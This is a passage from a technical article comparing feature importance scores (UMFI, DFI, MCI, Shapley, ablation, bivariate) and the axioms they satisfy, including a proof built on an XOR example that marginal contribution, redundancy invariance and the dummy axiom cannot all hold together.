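1. For each other feature x, fit a straight line a + b·f that predicts x from f.
2. Replace x with the residual x − a − b·f, the part that the line does not predict.
3. Train one model to predict Y from the residuals and another to predict Y from the residuals and f. The difference in their accuracy is the UMFI of f.

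The residuals always have zero correlation with f, which implies independence if the features are jointly normal. The transformation also loses no information, since anyone who knows f can recover x by adding a + b·f to the residuals. Regression is therefore optimal for jointly normal features. With other distributions the residuals can still depend on f, for example if heights vary more among older children than among younger ones.

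The other method is optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move the values of a variable so that they follow a chosen distribution. For a single continuous variable, this amounts to matching percentiles:

1. For each observation, find the percentile of x among observations with the same value of f.
2. Replace x with the value at that percentile in the whole data set.
3. Repeat for every other feature, then train the two models as before.

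Suppose f is age and x is height. A six-year-old who is taller than 90% of six-year-olds is assigned the height that exceeds the heights of 90% of all children in the data. The transformed heights then have the same distribution at every age. Few observations share an exact value of f, so in their main experiments Janssen and colleagues divided the observations into groups of 150 by their value of f and fitted a regression within each group.

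With either method, the analyst trains two models per feature, so 50 features need only 100 models.

Janssen and colleagues tested the two methods on the 50 genes from the breast cancer data. Before any transformation, a random forest could predict most genes from the other 49 with an R² (share of variance explained) above 0.2. This dependence was strongly nonlinear, so regression left much of it in place. After optimal transport, the forest could not predict any gene from the transformed versions of the others. But optimal transport altered the genes more. On a scale where 1 means that a gene and its transformed version are perfectly dependent, values were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 after optimal transport and usually near 1 after regression.

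Neither method fully removed the dependence in a data set of 643 river catchments, where a model could predict each of the 29 features from the others with an R² of at least 0.65. Janssen and colleagues still judged the importance scores reasonable, but their proofs about optimal transformations do not cover this case.

### Earache and gum chewing

In the earache example, smoking S and earache E are independent with variance 1, gum chewing is G = S + E, and Y = S. The data contain only E and G.

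To score earache, the analyst regresses G on E. The slope is 1, so the residual is G − E = S. This residual already predicts Y perfectly, so earache adds nothing and scores 0.

To score gum chewing, she regresses E on G. The slope is 1/2, so the residual is E − G/2 = (E − S)/2. It is independent of G and explains half the variance of Y. Adding G raises the explained share to 1, so gum chewing scores 1/2.

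The blood relation axiom requires this pattern. Both scores are below the ablation scores of 1/2 and 1, so UMFI violates the marginal contribution axiom for gum chewing and earache.

### Normal data: the same ranking as correlation

The UMFI scores in this example equal the bivariate scores. They do so whenever the features and the outcome are jointly normal, the analyst removes dependence by regression, and ν is explained variance. Since f is independent of the residuals, the best prediction of Y is the sum of the best predictions from f and from the residuals. These two predictions are independent, so their variances add, and f adds ν({f}). If Y has variance 1, this is ρ², the squared correlation between f and Y.

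With mutual information, UMFI is usually larger. Let R² be the share of the variance of Y that all the features together explain. The residuals explain a share of R² − ρ². For normal data, features that explain a share r provide −½ log₂(1 − r) bits, so

$$\mathrm{UMFI}_F(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\rho^2}{1-R^2}\right)$$

A feature whose correlation with Y is 0.5 scores 0.21 bits if the other features add nothing to it, and 0.5 bits if all the features together explain 75% of the variance in Y.

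The main theorem of Janssen and colleagues covers normal data when ν is mutual information or a rescaled version of it. They prove that UMFI, computed by regression, satisfies elimination, redundancy invariance and duplication symmetry. Under faithfulness it also satisfies the blood relation axiom. All four results follow from the formula:

- Adding a feature can raise R² but cannot lower it, so existing scores cannot fall.
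- A redundant feature leaves R² unchanged, so existing scores stay the same. For the data to remain normal, the redundant feature has to be a linear combination of the others.
- A feature and its copy have the same ρ², so their scores are equal.
- The score is zero exactly when ρ is zero. For normal data this means that f and Y are independent, and under faithfulness it means that they are not blood related.

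But the formula also shows that the theorem gives little reason to prefer UMFI to a simpler score. R² is the same for every feature in a data set, so UMFI ranks features by their squared correlation with Y, as the bivariate score does. The bivariate score satisfies the same four axioms under the same assumptions. UMFI is meant to detect interactions as well as associations, but jointly normal data contain no interactions, because the best prediction is a weighted sum of the features.

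### The elimination proof and the wider claims

Janssen and colleagues prove elimination without this formula, and some of their argument applies to other distributions:

1. Regression transforms each feature separately. Eliminating a feature h therefore deletes its residual from S_f and leaves the other residuals unchanged.
2. Because f is independent of S_f, I(Y; f | S_f) = I(f; Y, S_f), as in the earlier proof that MCI can equal the ablation score. The left-hand side is the UMFI of f.
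3. Deleting the residual of h leaves fewer variables on the right-hand side, so the UMFI of f cannot rise.

The equation in step 2 holds for any distribution as long as S_f is independent of f. Since f provides at least as much information about Y and S_f jointly as about Y alone, UMFI measured in bits is never below the bivariate score. A feature with zero UMFI is therefore independent of Y and, under faithfulness, not blood related to Y.

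The converse, that unrelated features score zero, is harder to guarantee without normal data. Janssen and colleagues prove it by assuming either that some causal graph containing f, S_f and Y is faithful to their joint distribution, or that f and S_f hold no information about Y that is available only in combination. Both assumptions exclude XOR, and under the second, UMFI again equals the bivariate score.

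Janssen and colleagues also claim that redundancy invariance and duplication symmetry hold for all distributions, but the parity example shows that whether this is true depends on which transformation the analyst chooses.

### One definition, several scores

In the parity example, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, Z = X₁ XOR X₂, and Y = X₁. Suppose the data contain only X₁ and X₂, and the analyst wants to score X₂. She can leave X₁ unchanged because it is already independent of X₂. X₁ alone determines Y, so X₂ adds nothing and scores 0.

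She could also replace X₁ with Z, which meets all three conditions: it is a function of the two features, it is independent of X₂, and together with X₂ it determines X₁. But Z alone provides no information about Y, so X₂ now adds a full bit and scores 1. These are the lowest and highest scores possible in this example, and both come from optimal transformations.

Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that optimal transformations are not unique, noting that rescaling one gives another. Rescaling does not change the score, but replacing X₁ with Z does.

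The same problem arises in the AND-OR example, where Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3) and all three bits are independent. If the analyst leaves f1 and f3 unchanged, f2 scores 0.25, as it does under MCI. If she replaces f1 with f1 XOR f2 and keeps f3, the transformation is still optimal. Knowing these two bits leaves one bit of uncertainty about Y in three of four cases. Adding f2 removes all of it, so f2 scores 0.75, the same as f1.

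Even with normal data, the score can depend on which transformation is used to remove dependence. Let f and g be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, let Y = g, and let ν be explained variance. Regression leaves g unchanged, so f scores 0. Suppose instead that we reverse the sign of g whenever f is negative. The result is independent of f, and anyone who also knows f can recover g from it. On its own, however, it explains none of the variance in g, because g is equally likely to have the same sign or the opposite one. So f scores 1 even though it is independent of Y. The theorem for normal data therefore applies to regression, but not to every optimal transformation.

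Other data sets have no optimal transformation. Suppose 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a cough, and the data contain only these two features. To score smoking, the analyst needs a function of smoking and cough that has the same distribution among smokers and non-smokers. The function can split smokers only into groups of 80% and 20%, and non-smokers only into groups of 10% and 90%. These proportions don't match, so the function must be constant, and it loses any information cough provides about the outcome. Continuous features avoid this problem because the analyst can match percentiles exactly. Janssen and colleagues tested UMFI only with continuous features.

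### When a redundant column changes UMFI

The regression and optimal transport procedures both transform the other features one by one. This guarantees at best that each transformed feature is individually independent of f, so the transformed features may still jointly depend on f.

Suppose the data contain Z and X₂, with Y still equal to X₁. To score X₂, the analyst leaves Z unchanged because it is independent of X₂. Z alone provides no information about Y, but Z and X₂ together determine Y, so X₂ scores 1.

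She then adds X₁, which is redundant because it equals Z XOR X₂. X₁ is also independent of X₂, so she leaves it unchanged. The transformed features are now Z and X₁, which determine Y without X₂, so the score of X₂ falls from 1 to 0.

This violates redundancy invariance, because adding a redundant feature changed an existing score, and elimination, because removing X₁ would raise the score again. The elimination proof does not apply here because Z and X₁ are each independent of X₂ but together determine it, so the equation in step 2 fails.

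The result contradicts a remark in the paper's supplement, where Janssen and colleagues write that under pairwise removal, the transformed features with and without a redundant feature are interchangeable, and that this is enough for redundancy invariance. They are not interchangeable in the parity example, because the transformed data contain all the information about Y with X₁ and none without it.

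For optimal transformations, Janssen and colleagues rely instead on a lemma that adding a redundant feature does not change which transformations are optimal. The lemma holds because the three conditions depend only on f, Y and the total information in F. They then choose the same transformation before and after the addition, which gives the same score. But a procedure that chose Z before the addition and X₁ afterwards would use an optimal transformation each time and still change the score of X₂ from 1 to 0. The lemma therefore shows that UMFI is redundancy-invariant if the transformations are chosen consistently, but not if any optimal transformation may be chosen each time.

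Chaining, a version of optimal transport that takes more computation, makes the transformed features jointly independent of f. It processes the features in sequence and removes each one's dependence on f and on the features already processed. Janssen and colleagues prove that chaining satisfies elimination by assuming that a new feature comes last and leaves the earlier transformed features unchanged. But with X₁, X₂ and Z in the data, the score of X₂ depends on the order. It is 0 if X₁ comes first, because nothing remains of Z, and 1 if Z comes first, because nothing remains of X₁.

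The analyst could remove the ambiguity by always taking the smallest score that any optimal transformation allows. This rule is redundancy-invariant, but when f1 and f2 cause Y = f1 XOR f2, it gives f1 a score of zero, because f1 XOR f2 is an optimal transformation of f2 and already equals Y. Taking the largest score would give X₂ a score of one bit when the data contain only X₁ and X₂, although X₂ is random noise and X₁ equals Y.

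### Disentangling all the features at once

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, also transform features to make them independent, but they transform the whole set once instead of once per feature. Their score, DFI, takes three steps:

1. Convert the features X₁, …, X_d into independent latent variables Z₁, …, Z_d.
2. Give each latent variable its ablation score, with explained variance as ν.
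3. Pass these scores back to the original features, according to how strongly each feature changes with each latent variable.

In symbols, the score of feature l is

$$\phi(X_l) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z]\,\big|\,Z_{-j}\bigr)\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[X_l\mid Z]}{\partial Z_j}\right)^{\!2}\right]$$

where Z₋ⱼ stands for all the latent variables except Zⱼ. The variance measures how much the prediction still varies when only Zⱼ is unknown, and the squared derivative measures how strongly X_l responds to Zⱼ.

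For normal features with variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, the latent variables are Z = Σ^(−1/2)X. Feature l receives a share (Σ^(1/2))ⱼₗ² of latent variable j's score, and the shares of each latent variable's score sum to 1. If Y is a linear function of the features plus noise, the scores sum to the explained variance. In this case, Du and colleagues recover Genizi's 1993 method for dividing R² among correlated features.

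When gum chewing is scaled to variance 1 in the earache example, the two latent variables score 0.15 and 0.85. Earache receives 85% of the first score and 15% of the second, for a total of 0.25, and gum chewing receives the other 0.75. Unlike UMFI, DFI gives earache a positive score.

One of the simulations by Du and colleagues shows the opposite situation, in which a feature predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with another. The outcome is 5X₁ plus noise, and X₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. The exact scores for both examples, as shares of the total explained variance, are:

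| Score | Earache | Gum chewing | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Ablation | 0.50 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| MCI | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| UMFI (regression) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 |
| DFI | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

DFI matches the Shapley value in both examples, and in any linear model with two normal features of variance 1. It therefore has the same problem with copies. As the correlation between X₁ and X₂ approaches 1, each feature's share approaches one half, although X₁ alone would receive the full amount. DFI then violates duplication invariance and elimination, as any score with a fixed total must.

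Du and colleagues also work through an example with two identical features, but choose the latent variables differently, so that one carries the shared signal and the other is unrelated noise. Each copy then receives full credit. So for the same pair of copies, DFI can either split the credit or give each copy full credit, depending on the transformation.

The DFI paper describes DFI as a family of scores that vary with the transport cost function, the distribution of the latent variables, and the amount of smoothing in the transport. An analyst should report these choices and check whether her conclusions change under different ones. The score is well defined once she has fixed them, whereas the three conditions for UMFI leave the choice of transformation open.

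Du and colleagues designed DFI to give a score of zero to any feature that is independent of the others and does not help predict Y once they are known. Earache meets neither requirement. They also derive confidence intervals, which are valid under smoothness conditions if the prediction function and the transport are estimated accurately enough. The usual intervals fail when the true score is zero, which is when an analyst most needs to know whether a feature matters.

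The totals have a simple meaning only when the latent variables do not interact. If Y is the product of two independent latent variables, each receives credit for the whole product, so their scores sum to twice the explained variance.

In practice, Du and colleagues compute the latent variables by removing the correlations between features and rescaling the result, which can leave other kinds of dependence in place. The three bits in the parity example are uncorrelated, so this procedure would treat them as independent, although any two determine the third. In another simulation, X₂ equals 3X₁² plus noise, so it depends on X₁ but has no linear correlation with it. Du and colleagues say their method does not model this setting correctly.

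Du and colleagues applied DFI to 611 HIV samples with 832 features in 14 groups, to find which features predict resistance to an antibody called VRC01. The three highest-scoring groups, which are correlated with each other, describe the antibody's binding site, the positions that vary together with it, and sites where sugars may attach to the virus. Du and colleagues interpret the high scores as evidence that all three groups carry the predictive signal, not that a model needs all three. They consider the ablation score more suitable for choosing which features to measure or keep.

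## Which axioms can hold together

None of the scores discussed so far satisfies all four axioms for explaining data on every data set. To determine whether any score can, let ν be mutual information, measured in bits.

### A score that satisfies all four

Giving every feature the score ν(F) satisfies marginal contribution and elimination, as well as the other two axioms. Adding a redundant column doesn't change ν(F), because the column adds no information about Y. A feature and its copy get the same score because all features do.

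The four axioms are therefore consistent. But this score only measures how well the whole data set predicts Y. A column of coin tosses in a medical data set would score as highly as blood pressure.

We can look for a smaller and more informative score. Suppose a score satisfies marginal contribution, elimination and redundancy invariance, and let S be any column that one can compute from the features in F. Adding S to the data leaves the score of f unchanged, because S is redundant. Once S is there, marginal contribution and elimination require f to score at least what it adds to S. So

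$$\mathrm{Imp}_F(f) \;\ge\; \max_{S = g(F)} \bigl[\nu(\{S, f\}) - \nu(\{S\})\bigr]$$

where g can be any function. The right-hand side is MCI with many more contexts, since a context can now be any column computable from F. This extended MCI satisfies all four axioms itself, so it is the smallest score that does.

The smallest score that satisfies all four axioms is still a bad score. Take the AND-OR example, Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), and add a column c of fair coin tosses that are independent of Y. The three original bits determine Y, so one can compute the column S = Y XOR c. S alone provides no information about Y, but S and c together determine it. Adding c to S therefore contributes 0.954 bits, which is all of ν(F). Similar contexts raise the scores of f2 and f3 to about 0.95, while f1 cannot score above 0.86. The score thus ranks random noise above f1, which the bivariate, ablation, Shapley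 and MCI scores all rank first.

### Adding the dummy axiom

The natural fix is to require a score of zero for useless features. The dummy axiom does this for any feature that adds nothing to any subset of the others. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* calls the axiom strict because, when ν is predictive power, it covers only features that are independent of the outcome and of all other features. The axiom covers slightly more than that, since it also applies to two copies of a random column, which depend on each other. But it still applies to few features, so it seems like a modest addition.

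No score satisfies marginal contribution, redundancy invariance and the dummy axiom together. The proof uses the parity example, in which X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, Z = X₁ XOR X₂, and Y = X₁.

1. Start with the columns X₁ and X₂. X₂ adds nothing by itself and nothing to X₁, so by the dummy axiom it scores 0.
2. Add Z, which is redundant because it is a function of X₁ and X₂. By redundancy invariance, X₂ still scores 0.
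3. Now start again with the columns Z and X₂. Z alone provides no information about Y, but Z and X₂ together determine it. The ablation score of X₂ is 1 bit, so by marginal contribution X₂ scores at least 1.
4. Add X₁, which is redundant because it equals Z XOR X₂. By redundancy invariance, X₂ still scores at least 1.
5. Both routes end with the same three columns, where X₂ would have to score 0 and at least 1.

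The proof does not use elimination or duplication symmetry. It also does not assume that the score is a function of ν, so the same contradiction arises for scores that use other properties of the data, or even a causal graph.

Any two of the marginal contribution, redundancy invariance and dummy axioms can hold together. The rule that gives every feature the score ν(F) satisfies marginal contribution and redundancy invariance. MCI satisfies marginal contribution and the dummy axiom, and the bivariate score satisfies redundancy invariance and the dummy axiom.

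Nobody seems to have published this result, but Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove a close relative. Partial information decomposition divides the information that several sources provide about a target into parts that the sources share, parts that only one source has, and parts that are available only in combination. Matthias and colleagues show that three properties of such a division conflict:

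- No part is negative.
- Information about a target with two components follows a chain rule: what the sources share about the whole target is what they share about one component, plus what they share about the other once the first is known.
- Relabelling the values of a source or of the target, without losing information, changes nothing.

Their proof also uses XOR. The sources are two independent fair bits, and the target consists of the first bit and the XOR of both. If one applies the chain rule starting with the first bit, the sources share no information about the target, but if one starts with the XOR, they share at least one bit. The target differs between the two calculations only in the order of its components. As in the proof above, XOR gives two descriptions of the same information that lead to different amounts, though here the target is rewritten instead of the features. Matthias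 and colleagues also show that any two of the three properties can hold together.

### A message and its key

Suppose an archivist has a message X₁ and a random key X₂. She can file the message in plain text with the unused key, or encrypt the message with the key and file the result Z with the key. In either case, anyone with access to the whole archive can read the message and convert one archive into the other.

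Destroying the key removes nothing of interest from the first archive but makes the second useless. The marginal contribution axiom requires the key's score in the second archive to reflect this loss, while the dummy axiom requires a score of zero in the first. But a redundancy-invariant score depends only on the key and the total information in the archive, which are the same in both cases, so the key must get the same score in both.

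*Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) connects the same distribution to cryptography. It gives XOR as an example of a purely synergistic interaction, in which two variables provide information about a third only together. Two people who each see a different one of the three bits cannot use them to agree on a secret key, because any two of the bits are independent.

### What redundancy invariance costs

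The contradiction occurs in almost any data set. Suppose the features have finitely many possible values and predict Y at all. Then any score that satisfies marginal contribution and redundancy invariance must be positive for every feature that varies.

Suppose the outcome is lung disease and the data contain smoking status and a coin toss. We compute a new column S by merging "smoker, heads" and "non-smoker, tails" into a single value and leaving the other two combinations separate. When S has the merged value, we can tell from the coin toss whether the person smokes. So S and the coin toss together contain the same information as the original data, but S alone predicts the disease less well. In a data set with only these two columns, the coin toss therefore has a positive ablation score, and marginal contribution requires its importance score to be positive too. Redundancy invariance then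 gives the coin toss the same importance score in the original data.

The same construction works for any varying feature f. We need two combinations of feature values that differ in f and give different probabilities for Y. Since the features predict Y, at least two combinations give different probabilities. If these have the same value of f, any combination with another value of f gives a different probability from at least one of them. Merging a suitable pair produces S.

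The other way to resolve the contradiction is to keep redundancy invariance and the dummy axiom and give up marginal contribution. The drawback is that any feature with a bivariate score of zero must then get zero importance, even if it is essential in combination with others.

To see why, imagine a hospital that calculates each patient's risk from all the features in its data and stores this best possible prediction. Let S be a single column that combines the stored prediction with every feature except f. S and f together contain the same information as the original data. Feature f adds nothing to S, because S already includes the best prediction. If f's bivariate score is zero, f also adds nothing by itself, so it is a dummy in the data set with S and f and must score zero there. By redundancy invariance, it also scores zero in the original data.

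Any score that satisfies these two axioms, including the bivariate score, must therefore give both f1 and f2 zero when Y = f1 XOR f2 for two fair bits, so it fails to detect XOR. If the score also changes gradually with the probabilities in the data, it must be close to zero when the bits are nearly fair.

This also explains why UMFI depends on which transformation the analyst chooses. Choosing transformations consistently makes UMFI redundancy-invariant. But then, whichever transformations are chosen, it must either give a positive score to some useless features or give zero to both bits of an XOR.

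### The six pairs

All four axioms for explaining data can hold together, so each of the six pairs can too. For each pair, the table gives a score that satisfies both axioms and, where possible, the dummy axiom as well.

| Pair | Score that satisfies both | Possible with the dummy axiom? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution, elimination | MCI | yes |
| Marginal contribution, redundancy invariance | ν(F) for every feature | no |
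| Marginal contribution, duplication symmetry | Ablation | yes |
| Elimination, redundancy invariance | Bivariate | yes |
| Elimination, duplication symmetry | MCI with at most one partner | yes |
| Redundancy invariance, duplication symmetry | Bivariate | yes |

"MCI with at most one partner" is the largest gain that a feature brings by itself or to one other feature. It satisfies elimination because removing features only removes partners. It also gives a feature and its exact copy equal scores, because they bring the same gain to every other partner and add nothing to each other. It fails the marginal contribution axiom because, when Y is the parity of three fair bits, each bit scores 0 although its ablation score is 1. It also fails the axiom that adding a redundant feature leaves the other scores unchanged. In the parity example with X₁, X₂ and Z, adding the redundant column Z raises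 the score of X₂ from 0 to 1.

Once we add the dummy axiom, marginal contribution with redundancy invariance is the only pair that fails. There are then two largest sets of axioms that can hold together:

- Marginal contribution, elimination and duplication symmetry, which MCI satisfies.
- Elimination, redundancy invariance and duplication symmetry, which the bivariate score satisfies.

Any combination of the four axioms that omits marginal contribution or redundancy invariance is a subset of one of these sets. Both sets include elimination and duplication symmetry, so neither of those axioms contributes to the conflict.

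Replacing redundancy invariance with duplication invariance removes the conflict. Catav and colleagues proved that MCI satisfies duplication invariance and the dummy axiom as well as marginal contribution, elimination and symmetry. Requiring that exact copies change nothing is therefore consistent with these axioms, but extending the requirement to every column computable from the others causes a contradiction.

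### Which score satisfies which axiom

The next table lists the five main scores. It also includes the efficiency axiom, which conflicts with three of the four axioms for explaining data, and the blood relation axiom, which conflicts with marginal contribution.

| Axiom | Bivariate | Ablation | Shapley | MCI | UMFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Elimination | yes | no | if gains never shrink | yes | if normal |
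| Duplication invariance | yes | no | no | yes | if normal |
| Redundancy invariance | yes | no | no | no | if normal |
| Duplication symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | if normal |
| Dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes | if normal |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Blood relation | if faithful | no | no | no | if normal and faithful |

"If gains never shrink" means that a feature never adds less when more features are already present. "If normal" means that the features and the outcome are jointly normal and the analyst removes dependence by linear regression. "If faithful" means that the data satisfy the faithfulness assumption.

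*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) proves duplication symmetry for the Shapley value when ν is explained variance. A feature and its copy add the same amount to every set of the remaining features, so they have equal values by Shapley's symmetry axiom.

For data that are not normal, most of the UMFI entries depend on the transformation. An analyst who chooses optimal transformations consistently can still violate the dummy axiom, for example by replacing X₁ with Z to score X₂.

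### Axioms that do not require interactions

For normal data, the bivariate score satisfies the same axioms as UMFI: elimination, redundancy invariance, duplication symmetry and, under faithfulness, blood relation. If ν is measured in bits, it also satisfies them for data that are not normal.

This complicates the case for UMFI, because Janssen and colleagues want a score that detects interactions. They write that the elimination axiom suggests a score should be expressive enough to capture complex interactions between features. The axiom allows a feature's score to rise when a feature it interacts with is added to the data, but does not require it to, so even a score that never changes when other features are added or removed satisfies the axiom.

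An even cruder rule, which gives 1 to every feature associated with Y and 0 to every other feature, also satisfies the same axioms under faithfulness. The blood relation axiom determines which features get a positive score, and none of the other axioms determines how large that score should be. The argument for UMFI over these simpler rules therefore has to come from simulations and real data, where UMFI detects interactions that the bivariate score misses.

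The marginal contribution axiom requires a score to detect interactions, because it sets a minimum score for any feature that improves the prediction made from all the others. But any other axiom that required a positive score for the two bits of an XOR would also contradict redundancy invariance and the dummy axiom.

### Ways out

One option is for the analyst to choose in advance a set of basic features, none of which is a function of the others, and to treat every other column as derived from them. She scores each feature by the largest gain it brings to any set of basic features, and she never removes a basic feature while keeping columns derived from it. With these restrictions, all four axioms and the dummy axiom can hold. Adding a derived column changes no existing score, because gains are measured only against sets of basic features. The proof of the contradiction no longer applies,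 because it starts from a data set that contains only Z and X₂, which is not allowed if X₁ and X₂ are basic.

The choice of basic features then determines the scores. X₂ gets 0 if X₁ and X₂ are basic, and 1 if Z and X₂ are. Sometimes there is a natural choice, such as height and weight when a nurse measures them and a computer calculates body mass index from them. But the natural choice may not suit the question. In the earlier disease example, height gets a positive score when height and weight are basic, but zero when height and body mass index are.

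As Kumar and colleagues point out, an analyst who uses the Shapley value faces a similar choice because she has to decide which features count as players. Naming the basic features at least makes that decision explicit.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* instead assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggests filtering out repeated features or choosing one representative from each group. Redundancy invariance then never applies. But an analyst with X₁, X₂ and Z has to drop one of them to meet this assumption, and X₂ is noise if she drops Z but essential if she drops X₁. So filtering requires the same choice as naming basic features.

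The assumption also excludes only exact redundancy. Suppose Z is wrong 1% of the time. It is then no longer a function of X₁ and X₂, so the assumption allows all three columns. Adding Z to X₁ and X₂ still raises the MCI of X₂ from 0 to 0.92. Someone who objected to the increase when Z was exact would have little reason to accept this one.

The remaining option is to weaken one of the three conflicting axioms. Weakening the marginal contribution axiom does not resolve the conflict unless one gives up most of it. Even if the axiom only required a positive score for features with a positive ablation score, X₂ would still need a positive score in one data set and zero in the other.

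Weakening the dummy axiom does not help much either. An axiom that gave zero only to pure noise would lead to the same contradiction, because X₂ is a fair coin toss, independent of both X₁ and Y. When features have finitely many values, only features that never vary can still get zero.

*Feature Importance* (2023) questions whether axioms for statistical models should refer to all submodels, as Shapley's do. Restricting the dummy axiom to the full model would make the conflict worse, because every feature that adds nothing to all the others together would have to score zero. X₂ would have to score zero when the data contain X₁ and X₂, so the original contradiction would remain. f1 would also have to score zero when Y = f1 XOR f2 and the data contain a copy of f1. Marginal contribution and elimination require f1 to score at least 1 bit in that case, so they would conflict with the restricted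 axiom even without redundancy invariance.

Redundancy invariance is the best candidate for weakening, but the weaker version has to be narrow. Restricting it to columns computed from a single existing feature still leads to a contradiction if the analyst also wants elimination. In the earlier example, Y = a and the data contain a random bit k and the combined column W = (a, a XOR k). The dummy axiom gives k a score of zero. Adding V = a XOR k must not change that score, because V is a function of W alone. But k adds 1 bit of information about Y to what V provides, so marginal contribution and elimination require k to score at least 1.

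MCI does satisfy a version that covers only exact copies and lossless codes. Under this version, recoding or merging columns without losing information cannot change existing scores. It does not cover body mass index, because one cannot recover height and weight from it. Adding body mass index to the data may therefore still reveal that an existing feature is more useful than it seemed.

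## The opposing view: credit only for information no other feature supplies

MCI can give a feature a high score even when other features supply the same information. Researchers who work on variable selection, the task of finding a small set of inputs that predicts as well as the full set, regard this as a mistake. They would give a feature no importance if the other features already contain all its information about the outcome.

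### The minimal axiom

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, by Angel Reyero Lobo, Pierre Neuvial and Bertrand Thirion, turns this view into one axiom. Let X_j be a feature and X₋ⱼ all the other features. The minimal axiom requires

$$\mathrm{Imp}_F(X_j) = 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad X_j \text{ is independent of } Y \text{ given } X_{-j}$$

The right-hand side means that X_j adds no information about Y once all the other features are known. When ν is mutual information, this is true exactly when the ablation score is zero. The ablation score therefore satisfies the axiom, while the bivariate, Shapley and MCI scores do not.

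Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two normal features, X₀ and X₁, that have a correlation of 0.6. The outcome depends only on X₀. If Y equals X₀ and both features have variance 1, the scores in explained variance are:

| Score | X₀ | X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.64 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.36 |

Removing X₁ would lose no information, yet the Shapley value and MCI both give it credit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider such credit a potential false discovery in scientific work.

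Their main argument for the axiom is practical. Under suitable conditions, the features with positive scores form the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative. Statisticians have many tests for whether a feature belongs to this set, and some limit the expected share of false discoveries. A scientist who keeps the ten highest-ranked features has no such guarantee.

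### What happens to a feature and its copy

Suppose f is the only feature and it predicts Y. The minimal axiom requires f to have a positive score. If we add an exact copy g, f supplies no information that g lacks, so f must now score zero. Adding g lowers f's score, which violates elimination. Because g is redundant, the change also violates duplication invariance and redundancy invariance. Duplication symmetry still holds, because f and g both score zero.

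Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others, which excludes this case, but the conflict with elimination remains. In the example above, neither feature is a function of the other, yet X₁ must have a positive score when it is the only feature and a zero score once X₀ is present.

The assumption also allows features that are interchangeable without being copies. The two clinics described earlier each record whether a patient smokes and add their own random case number. Neither record determines the other, but each is independent of lung disease given the other. Both records must therefore score zero, and the set of important features is empty even though the records predict the disease.

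A stronger assumption, that any value of one feature can occur with any values of the others, would exclude this case too. The clinic records violate it because a patient cannot be a smoker in one and a non-smoker in the other.

### Should correlation affect the score?

The minimal axiom determines which features get zero credit, but not how much the others get. In *Feature Importance*, Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman also give X₁ no credit in the example above, but they object to lowering the score of X₀. If the correlation rises from 0.6 to 0.99, the ablation score of X₀ falls from 0.64 to 0.02, although Y still equals X₀. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion and worry that users will conclude Y hardly depends on X₀.

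They propose three axioms. Let μ(x) be the average outcome when the features have values x.

- Functional dependence: a feature scores zero exactly when μ does not depend on it.
- Correlation-free: the score must not depend on how the feature is related to the other features. It may depend on how Y responds to the features, on the distribution of the feature itself, and on the joint distribution of the others.
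- Linear agreement: if μ(x) is a weighted sum of the features, the score of each feature is the square of its weight.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that functional dependence agrees with the minimal axiom when the outcome is μ(X) plus independent noise. The two can differ when a feature affects only the spread of the outcome, as bet size did in the gambling example.

Decorrelated LOCO is one score that satisfies all three axioms. It is the ablation score a feature would have if it were independent of the others and Y responded to the features as before, divided by the feature's variance. In the example, it gives 1 to X₀ and 0 to X₁, whatever their correlation. Since it satisfies the minimal axiom here, that axiom alone does not require a feature's score to fall as its overlap with others grows.

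The three axioms still conflict with elimination. When X₁ is the only feature, the best prediction is 0.6X₁, so linear agreement gives X₁ a score of 0.36. Adding X₀ reduces that score to zero. Linear agreement also makes scores depend on the features' units, as regression slopes do, unless the analyst standardises the features first.

The axioms give no answer for exact copies. If X₁ and X₂ are identical, Y = X₁ and Y = X₂ fit the data equally well, so nobody can determine the weights. Verdinelli and Wasserman think the importance of each feature cannot be estimated in this case. They prefer this conclusion to using the Shapley value, which divides the credit among the copies, so each looks unimportant when there are many.

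They also admit that "correcting for correlation is a Faustian bargain". Calculating what would happen if a feature were independent of the others requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur. In one simulation, Y is 5W plus noise, and another feature is 3W² plus noise. Making the two features independent would often pair a small W with a large value of the other feature, which almost never happens in the data. The estimated decorrelated score was much too low.

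Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend a compromise, which divides the ablation score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. For X₀ this is 0.64/0.64 = 1. In any linear model the ratio equals the feature's squared weight, but in other models correlation can still distort it. When two features are near-copies, the ablation score and the unpredicted variance are both close to zero, so small estimation errors can change the ratio greatly.

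Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that some users want correlation to lower a score. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, while the neighbourhood adds something different. Someone who wants to know what each feature uniquely contributes should discount rooms and floor area, but someone who wants to know which features are useful for prediction should not, because both are. They leave this choice to the user and insist only on the condition for a score of zero.

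### Taking the smallest gain

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, start from the same gains as the Shapley value but take the smallest instead of the average:

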